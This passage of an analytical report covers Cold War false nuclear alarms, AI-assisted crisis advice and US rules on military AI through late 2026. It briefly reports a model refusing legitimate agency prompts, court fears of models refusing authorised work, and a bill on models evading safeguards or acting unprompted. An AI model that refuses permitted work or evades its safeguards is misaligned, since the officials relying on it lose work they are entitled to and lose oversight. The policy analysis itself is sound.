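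Petrov correctly judged the warning false because his superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and the display showed only five missiles. If the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, he would have had reason to believe the attack was real. The Soviet Union apparently responded by putting satellites into a different orbit, so that at least one could view the American missile fields without the glare. This added a second viewing angle using the same kind of sensor.

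In the Norwegian case the sensors worked correctly. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile fired from an American submarine, one that might explode high in the atmosphere to blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his military advisers.

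The rocket was real, so the Russians had to work out what it was for. Looking at it again could not tell them, but they could check for missiles from the United States, which a first strike would also require. Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields around the clock, and Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack. The scientists' side had announced the launch beforehand, but this did not prevent the alarm.

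### Did the safeguards work, or cause the failures?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that false alarms of this kind are "normal accidents", failures that are bound to occur in systems so complex and closely connected that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Adding backups and extra checks can make matters worse because each one is another part that may fail and may hide faults elsewhere. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan added that this redundancy can also make people check less carefully, because they expect someone else to check, and make organisations take greater risks, because they feel protected.

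The American alarms closely fit the technical part of his argument. The November data came from a test meant to make the computers reliable. The false numbers in June travelled in messages meant to show that the lines worked. On 3 June, the conference that was supposed to close the incident led to an aircraft taking off, and the search for the fault then caused the alarm of 6 June.

Some reply that people caught every error. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because the human part prevented any irrevocable reaction, and they rejected the idea that the United States had come close to nuclear war. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) pointed out that SAC had kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. Starting engines on the ground was a much milder step, and crews practised it often. Huessy, who supports land-based missiles, still uses the senators'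 findings in the opinion column *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to argue that critics exaggerate the danger.

Officials were less confident in private. In his first memo to Carter after the June alarms, Brown wrote, "I consider the situation to be very serious", and asked for the repairs to proceed with as little publicity as possible. GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". False events were still occurring then, according to a summary of that testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

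Sagan asks what officers would have done if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither happened, so the record doesn't show how they would have responded. Time also matters, since accidental war was much more likely in Marsh's model if the United States launched on warning alone than if it launched only under attack.

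Comparing warnings with direct sensor data worked every time. Most of the trouble came from safeguards that sent additional messages or set off automatic reactions. This suggests judging a proposed safeguard by whether it gives people independent evidence, and being warier of one that only adds another step.

### Which lessons apply to language models

A language model's errors are more like the November false alarm than the June ones. In June the numbers were absurd, and officers could see that missiles reported as having landed had not. In November the display showed an attack that people had designed to be plausible, and only the sensors showed that it was false. A model's false statements are usually plausible too, and they appear in the format readers expect. The 2026 report about a Chinese ship's cargo was convincing enough for US forces to prepare to intercept the ship.

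The Joint Chiefs' order of June 1980 therefore adapts well to AI. A modern version would forbid commanders to move forces based on a claim that an AI helped produce until someone had confirmed it in the original source. In the case of the Chinese ship, someone would have had to find the intercept, photograph or shipping record that identified the cargo before forces prepared to board. The rule would also require keeping people who can access and read those sources, which is the purpose of an AI-free channel.

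Some of the smaller repairs also have equivalents for language models. NORAD's display of outgoing messages let the sender see what the recipients saw. An analyst could likewise see the final version of a summary before it reaches a leader, and notice that the broken recording and the spring exercise have disappeared from the Taiwan report. The new format for line checks kept routine traffic from looking like a warning, and a provenance label can similarly keep AI-drafted text from looking like a person's writing. Under Hart and Goldwater's division of jobs, one model would not both judge whether an attack is coming and draft the response.

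The error-detecting codes would not work for a language model's summaries. The codes check whether a message arrived exactly as it was sent, but a summary is supposed to differ from its source, so no such calculation can show that it left out an important sentence. A second model is also not equivalent to a second kind of sensor. A radar and a satellite measure different physical things, while two models may read the same mistaken report. How much their agreement adds depends on how independent their errors are.

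The largest difference concerns intentions. A satellite can show whether landing ships near Taiwan are taking on fuel, but not whether leaders in Beijing have decided to invade. The Soviet Union tried to automate such a judgment. VRYAN, a computer program created in 1979, estimated the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Such a program could reach the wrong conclusion even if all its data were correct, and radar could not reveal the error.

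The Norwegian case suggests a partial solution. Officials can ask what else would be true if the judgment were right, then look for it. If the Chinese brigade is preparing to land on Thursday, other units should be loading ammunition and hospitals near the coast should be clearing beds. This replaces part of a question about intentions with questions that officials can answer using sensors and agents. It is slower and less certain than checking a radar, because an opponent can hide preparations or stage them as a bluff, and may not have decided what to do.

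Mistakes about intentions are also harder to learn from. A false missile warning is proved false within about half an hour, when nothing lands, so NORAD could investigate its errors and fix them. If a government wrongly concludes that a rival is about to attack and moves forces in response, the rival may well become more hostile, which will make the wrong judgment look correct.

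## What did the 2024 US memorandum on AI require, and what replaced it?

From October 2024 to June 2026, US national security agencies had to warn readers when an analysis came from an AI alone. They also had to test AI systems, and take steps against over-reliance, before using them for high-risk purposes. NSPM-11 withdrew these rules. It has its own testing requirement and bans vendors from disabling AI systems that the military depends on, but it leaves most of the detail to later documents. The most important was due by 3 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published it.

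President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. It set the policy, and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, released the same day, contained the detailed rules. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum was nearly 40 pages long and was the most comprehensive statement of US policy on the subject until then. Only a small part of the memorandum is relevant to advice in a crisis.

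### Whom the rules bound

Both documents were presidential directives, so officials had to obey them, but the Framework expressly gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

The orders covered the 18 members of the intelligence community and any other agency that used AI as part of a national security system. That legal category includes classified networks and the systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. A CIA analyst and a staff officer at a military command would both have had to follow the orders.

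The memorandum's definition of a covered agency excluded the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. In the Taiwan example, the rules would have applied to the intelligence summary and the Department of Defense's options paper, but not if council staff had used a model to condense both into the single page the president is most likely to read. NSPM-11 does not repeat the exclusion. It applies to agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role", so it is unclear whether the council's staff are covered.

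### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The Framework sorted risky uses of AI into two lists, prohibited and high-impact. Agencies could not get waivers for prohibited uses. They could use AI for high-impact purposes if they followed a set of minimum practices or obtained waivers from them.

Most of the nine prohibited uses concerned individual rights, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their freedom of speech. One clause protected the human role in presidential nuclear decisions. Another, which applied to material that reaches leaders, barred agencies from circulating reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless they warned readers of this.

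A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to national security. The Framework also required agencies to presume that certain uses were high-impact, including using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence. A report written by AI alone therefore needed both the warning and the minimum practices. If Semafor was right that no human wrote the CIA report that Michael Ellis mentioned in April 2026, both rules probably applied to it.

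The word "solely" weakened the requirement, because an analyst who rewrote a few sentences or added one report from a human source could argue that the result no longer rested solely on AI. Most model output that reaches leaders in a crisis is likely to combine AI and human work in this way. If a model had omitted the spring exercise from the Taiwan summary and an analyst had then tidied the wording, readers would probably have received no warning.

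That summary might still have met the broader test, which covered AI output that was a principal basis for a risky decision. But agencies had to review each use of AI against the definition. If thousands of analysts use a tool for routine summaries, an agency may not see it as the basis for a decision about war until a crisis has started.

### What agencies had to do before using high-impact AI

The minimum practices took effect on 22 April 2025, 180 days after the Framework came out, and covered both existing and new systems. Six of them matter most for crisis advice.

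- Agencies had to assess benefits and risks in advance. They had to show that the AI suited the task better than the alternatives, document how it might fail and examine the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, they were not supposed to use it.
- They had to test the system in a realistic context. The Framework did not define "realistic". For a model that drafts options, a serious test would include incomplete reports and a deadline, since GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline in Payne's games.
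- Where practicable, someone who had not taken part in developing the system had to evaluate it for its intended use.
- Agencies had to develop processes against over-reliance, and the Framework named automation bias as an example. It left the choice of method to them.
- Operators needed training in the specific product, including its limits and the ways it was likely to fail, and agencies had to assess them.
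- Agencies had to keep monitoring the system once it was in use, and people had to review at intervals whether its risks and circumstances had changed.

Under the first of these requirements, an agency that wanted a model to draft options for a crisis would have had to show, through metrics or a reasoned analysis, that the model did the job better than staff working without one. None of the simulations from 2024 to 2026 provides such a comparison.

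The independent review was weaker, because the agency's own Chief AI Officer, the senior official in charge of its AI, could conduct it. The Framework required the reviewer to be independent of the system's developers but not of the agency that wanted to use it. This made the review less independent than the outside commission Odom wanted after the false warnings of 1980.

Each agency also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each. That would have given one official close to the president a list of the uses of AI that could strongly influence important decisions.

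The Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a specific system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer could not delegate this decision and had three days to report it to the department head and the national security adviser. The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers every year.

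In a crisis, an agency could easily have argued that testing would impede critical operations. But the waiver would have left a record of which safeguard the agency skipped and why, and an inspector general could have read it afterwards.

### What agencies carried out

On 17 January 2025, 85 days after the memorandum and three days before President Trump took office, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed her office's directive for the intelligence agencies, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It ordered the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to set up a common risk management system that included at least the Framework's restrictions and minimum practices. Agencies had to keep inventories, report waivers within three days, audit their AI periodically and list their models in a shared register.

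ICD 505 also went further than the Framework. Agencies had to tell recipients when AI had produced or "substantially influenced" the data they received, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevented it. That wording covers a lightly edited AI summary, which "solely" would have excluded. The directive also required that staff be able to challenge and reject a model's recommendations.

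ODNI later amended the directive to reflect orders, mostly about diversity programmes, that Trump had signed on 20 January 2025. The amended text still cited the 2024 memorandum and Framework as the source of its minimum practices. The memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months under Trump before he rescinded it.

ICD 505 is good evidence that the agencies adopted the rules, but not that they followed them. No public record appears to contain a completed risk assessment, realistic test or inventory for a model used in crisis advice. In March 2026, almost a year after the minimum practices took effect, ODNI was still developing "the policy framework, governance, and standards" to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity and other fields, according to its *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*.

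The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo circulated in spring 2026, when the 2024 rules were probably still in force, so their withdrawal in June does not explain the error. If the chatbot's claim was the main reason for preparing to board the ship, this use of the chatbot appears to fit the definition of high-impact. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had classified the use that way or tested the chatbot for such work.

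### What NSPM-11 put in their place

In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House justified replacing the 2024 memorandum by arguing that it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. The claim about vendors is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's text, which asked for procurement changes to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems.

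Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds the memorandum "and associated guidance", which clearly includes the Framework. The table compares the published texts.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum and Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by AI alone | Warning to readers, plus the minimum practices | No equivalent |
| Risk assessment | For each high-impact use, before the agency relies on it | A joint strategy for risk management and assurance, due within 120 days |
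| Testing | In a realistic context, for high-impact uses | For AI systems across the national security agencies, using standard methods still to come |
| Independent review | Where practicable, by someone outside the development work | No equivalent |
| Over-reliance | Processes to reduce it, with automation bias named | No direct equivalent |
| Training | In the specific product and its likely failures | A general curriculum that includes AI's limitations |
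| Inventory | Every year, to the national security adviser | Reporting requirements left to a later policy |
| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard | Let an agency keep using a company whose contract it would otherwise have to end |
| Accountability | Clear human accountability for decisions based on AI | Commanders and agency heads responsible for duties on speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties |
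| Disabling by vendors | No equivalent | No company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade a system, or materially change it without approval |

On testing, NSPM-11 is broader than the 2024 rules but less specific. Its duty is not limited to high-impact uses, and it requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was meant for, which is a useful standard for a crisis. However, all four terms describe the AI system, so a model could meet every definition while the people reading its summaries trusted them too much. The 2024 rules on warnings and over-reliance addressed that risk.

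The accountability clause is also narrower than its language about the chain of command suggests. Commanders, directors and agency heads must ensure that their organisations meet "these obligations". In context, that means respecting civil liberties and privacy, and not using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. An analyst who passed on a false cargo report would not have breached any of these obligations. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* adds that NSPM-11 does not define the banned practices or explain how the bans would be enforced.

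The rule on vendors is new, and it would help in a crisis, because a government that relies on a model to sort intercepts during a blockade needs it to keep working. The rule also requires federal knowledge and approval before a company materially changes a system, so an agency has the chance to repeat its tests. However, a developer who discovered a dangerous fault could not simply switch the system off. The administration wrote the clause amid a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

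### Did the new memorandum remove the guardrails?

The privacy group EPIC thinks NSPM-11 removed guardrails on AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC points out that the 2024 Framework prohibited certain uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices, and that NSPM-11 contains no such framework. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States.

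*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate, less critical assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, two former officials at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Department of Defense, sees "more continuity than change". He argues that both memorandums rest on the same sound principle, that humans in the chain of command remain responsible for how the military uses AI, but he doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to apply it.

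Horowitz is right about the principle of human responsibility, but the 2024 documents backed it with specific duties, and most of those relevant to crisis advice have no published successor. An official who believes in human responsibility still needs to know when a model wrote a paragraph, and NSPM-11 does not require anyone to disclose this. On this subject the published texts support EPIC's reading, although EPIC is concerned with civil liberties rather than the quality of advice.

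Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, believes the government has moved in-house the work of establishing that a system can be trusted, which he calls assurance. He says the Biden administration sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while NSPM-11 has the national security agencies test them and makes assurance a term of the contract. He thinks the new policy requires both speed and safeguards.

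This contrast is overstated for advice. Under the 2024 memorandum, the civilian body tested whether models could help with tasks such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Section 3.3(d) left the evaluation of systems for the government's own national security use to the agencies that wanted to use them, so that testing was already in-house. The new elements are common methods for all the agencies, a proposed test range and the threat of losing a contract. These could make testing more consistent if the agencies implement them.

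Other commentators disagree partly because they compare NSPM-11 with policies from different dates, though both comparisons are fair. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with the Biden memorandum and finds a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares NSPM-11 with Trump's 2025 orders, which aimed to remove regulation, and finds the administration becoming more careful.

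### The missing documents and the rules that remain

NSPM-11 rescinded the old rules immediately but allowed 90 days to write the new ones. By early December 2026, the gap between the old and new rules appeared to have lasted six months.

The governance policy due by 3 September is the document most likely to settle the argument over guardrails. NSPM-11 assigned it to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and, where appropriate, match the rules for civilian agencies in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Those rules have their own high-impact category, with testing, impact assessments and human oversight, so a policy that followed them closely could restore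 much of what the Framework required. It would not necessarily restore the warning on AI-written intelligence, a problem most civilian agencies do not have.

There is no public sign that the policy exists. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* describes the committee's role, but it covers cybersecurity and is not that policy.

There is also no public sign of the classified annex, which was due on the same day, though the White House could have issued it in secret. The defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit the testing methods to two White House officials for review. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. The methods were to be published afterwards only "where appropriate", so a lack of publication would not prove that they missed it.

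The delay may have kept some of the old safeguards in force. NSPM-11 requires agencies to rewrite their own rules after the new guidance appears, so without the guidance they have less reason to start. ICD 505 rests on the National Security Act and other standing authorities and does not list the 2024 memorandum among them, which is a reasonable argument that it is still in force. The counterargument is that ICD 505 counts as "associated guidance", because it was written to advance the memorandum's goals and takes its minimum practices from the Framework.

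Public pages do not establish which intelligence community AI policies are in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes ICD 505, but it is on an archive site, so the listing does not show whether the directive is still in force. The intelligence community's page for its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed the 2024 Framework in July 2026, a month after it was rescinded, probably because nobody had updated the page.

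Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law, while Horowitz asks it only to keep paying close attention to how agencies use AI for national security. Some duties are already in statute, so a presidential memorandum cannot repeal them. A law summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to maintain AI policies with minimum standards for evaluating models, including continuous monitoring, audit documentation and tests for weaknesses. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on future AI and a framework for assessing models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). These duties cover how agencies evaluate and document their models, but not what leaders are told about the origin of the documents they read.

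## What may US military staffs do with generative AI?

As of late 2026, Department of Defense staff may use a language model for any lawful task if the department has approved the model for the kind of data involved. These tasks include summarising intelligence and drafting options for a commander. Officials hold the user and the chain of command responsible for the result. The department's best-known rule on human judgment covers weapons, so it does not apply to a model that only gives advice.

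### From pauses to a platform for everyone

The Defense Department was wary at first. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to study the uses and risks of generative AI, and it issued interim guidance later that year. The Navy's acting chief information officer advised against using commercial models for operational work, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its members from using web-based tools with government data. Both were worried about leaks. In December 2024 the department closed the task force and published a toolkit to help project teams find and reduce the risks of generative AI.

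Access then widened quickly. In 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and that December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their models on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

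That wording reflects a policy that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set on 9 January 2026. He ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In his memo, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he accepted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

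AI companies' usage policies often ban uses that the law allows. Under the new contracts, only the law and the department's own policies limit how the military may use the models. US law does not generally restrict what an officer may ask a model about strategy, so the limits on using models for crisis advice come almost entirely from department policy.

### What users may enter, and who answers for the result

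The ordinary classification system determines what data staff may give a model. When GenAI.mil launched, the department cleared it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Staff may put classified material only into a model on a network cleared for that material's classification level. In the Taiwan example, an officer could not paste the intercepted message into GenAI.mil, but could give it to a model on a suitable classified network.

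Staffs may not use some AI products, regardless of the data involved. The fiscal 2026 defence act bans DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI products, and the department is also removing Anthropic's model, Claude.

The department tested Claude before staff used it. Each time Anthropic supplied a new version, the department and outside cloud companies evaluated it on prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with people's. Anthropic gave the court this evidence, and the government did not rebut it. It is the best public sign that the department tests models in something like realistic conditions, though it is unclear from the court's account whether any of the prompts involved a crisis.

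The rules on checking are less clear. A department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. So an officer who signs an AI-drafted options paper is answerable for it. But a lawful paper can still be wrong, and in the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst's use of a chatbot may have been lawful. The official's statement doesn't specify which claims the officer should trace to a source, or who should do it when the officer has ten minutes.

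Staff in different jobs may also work under different rules. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to the intelligence community, so if ICD 505 is still in force, they generally have to tell recipients when AI substantially influenced their work. The directive does not bind an operations planner at a regional command, who might summarize an analyst's report and leave out the notice.

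The department has also written rules for particular tasks. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The procedures do not cover using AI for advice.

### Why the weapons directive does not cover advice

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials often cite it as proof that people remain in charge of military AI.

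This requirement can be met without anyone controlling the weapon by hand, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, and section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days.

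A language model that drafts options falls outside this system because it is not part of a weapon. A commander who follows its advice to strike has still exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the advice was misleading. The directive also doesn't require senior officials to review the model before staff use it to draft options.

Targeting software is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking the steps of an attack should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that updating the existing definition would be enough. Even the wider definition would probably not cover a staff paper on whether to go to war.

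NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. By early December the department did not appear to have published an update, though it may have finished one without announcing it. An earlier defence act requires the department to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members may know more than the public. The stated purpose of the update is to keep pace with AI's capabilities, and the department could do that without extending the directive to cover advice.

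Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he is not very concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is reasonable for weapons, because users can usually see when a weapon fails. It is weaker for advice, because an officer who never learns that a summary was wrong has no reason to demand a better tool.

### Can a company limit how the military uses its model?

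Companies that make language models can also set their own limits, and the dispute between Anthropic and the department tested how well those limits hold.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

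On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

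#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
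| Law | A 2010 law on sabotage of military systems through their suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work |

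The courts also disagreed about the danger. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In San Francisco, unrebutted evidence showed that once the department has installed a model, the model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

The appeals court majority worried about what Judge Gregory Katsas called "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Training alone can make a model refuse a request, even without remote access. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military user could run into the same problem during a crisis. Testing each version on the work it will do should catch many such refusals beforehand.

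The appeals ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By 10 September, the department had already moved 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

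Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a victory would not restore the two limits, because even the San Francisco court that ruled for Anthropic accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier.

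#### Should companies set such limits?

The strongest reason to let developers set limits is that they know how their models fail. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess its military expertise. Company limits can also fill a gap in the law until Congress acts. They are part of a contract, so a president cannot simply rescind them the way Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum.

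The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, takes the opposing view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people, and that a vendor's power to withhold access or set conditions on it creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

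As an example, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Nobody could defend such a call when a president has minutes to decide. Amodei said publicly that the department makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

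Both sides probably overstated how much the limits could do. The limits existed only in the contract and depended on the department's willingness to obey them, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude and had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use. The version of Claude for national security users gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring system could not stop an answer.

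Neither limit covered advice, so under Anthropic's terms an officer could apparently still have asked Claude to summarise the Taiwan intercept or propose ways to deter a landing. A company could in principle forbid its model to recommend, say, a first strike, but the department would then turn to other suppliers, as it did in 2026. Such a limit would last only if every leading company insisted on it or Congress made it law. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, which makes a united refusal less likely.

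Developers could usefully share what they know about failures even without a veto. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose incidents in which their models had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. The companies would also have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days. Such reporting seems a better use of the developer's expertise in a crisis than a contract clause, because the department would learn about the fault and could decide what to do about it.

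### What Congress has required, and what it may add

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to create a team, led by its chief AI office, to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. The team must set performance standards and testing procedures, decide how closely to assess a model based on the risk of its final use, and develop a process for reviewing and approving uses. Such a process could treat the same model differently when it drafts crisis options than when it drafts a travel request, which would be an improvement on approving the product alone.

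The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, which has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Developers release new models several times a year, so some models now in use will be out of use before the department has to assess them.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They also criticise the definition of a major system, which covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year. This includes GenAI.mil but would exclude a specialised planning tool used by 60 officers at one headquarters, even though the tool's advice might reach the president. Congress could fix this by adding any system that supports decisions about the use of force, however many people use it.

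Section 1535 requires the department to set up a committee of senior officials on future AI. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027 and must include a strategy with safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no budget or staff of its own. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the department had set it up by the April deadline.

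#### The 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026, goes further. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and specify what systems need to satisfy it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The draft would also ban AI in nuclear launch decisions.

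Most of these requirements suit weapons better than advice. An officer can already "shut down" an options paper by ignoring it, but is unlikely to do so if they believe it. NOTUS reports that one provision, which is closer to staff work, would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. The bill's text does not define that judgment, so an officer who approved a model's plan after reading it for two minutes might well comply.

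The draft's rules on records are more concrete and would require systems to keep the data and logic they used to select targets. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could check whether an AI system had proposed the school as a target and which data it had used, instead of relying on officials' recollections.

The department would also have to keep an incident repository with data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Other commands should learn from near misses like the false report about the Chinese ship, but the department would have to record that report only if the final law covers analysts' chatbots as well as weapons and targeting systems.

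The draft makes the department's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough money to do that testing.

The House version is less demanding. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress does not appear to have passed a final version. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, and on 3 December Congress was weighing whether to add stricter controls on chip exports, according to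 The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). House and Senate negotiators could still drop the Senate's AI provisions. Until those provisions become law, the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons rests mainly on a directive that the department can rewrite.

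## Do any rules keep AI advice out of nuclear decisions?

No published rule forbids AI from advising a leader on whether to use nuclear weapons. Most rules and promises since 2022 concern the launch itself. A few are broader, but they require only that a human take part in preparing the advice. In 2026 a Senate committee backed a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, and one senator proposed banning AI from choosing the targets. Neither text would clearly stop a model from recommending a strike.

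### Four possible bans

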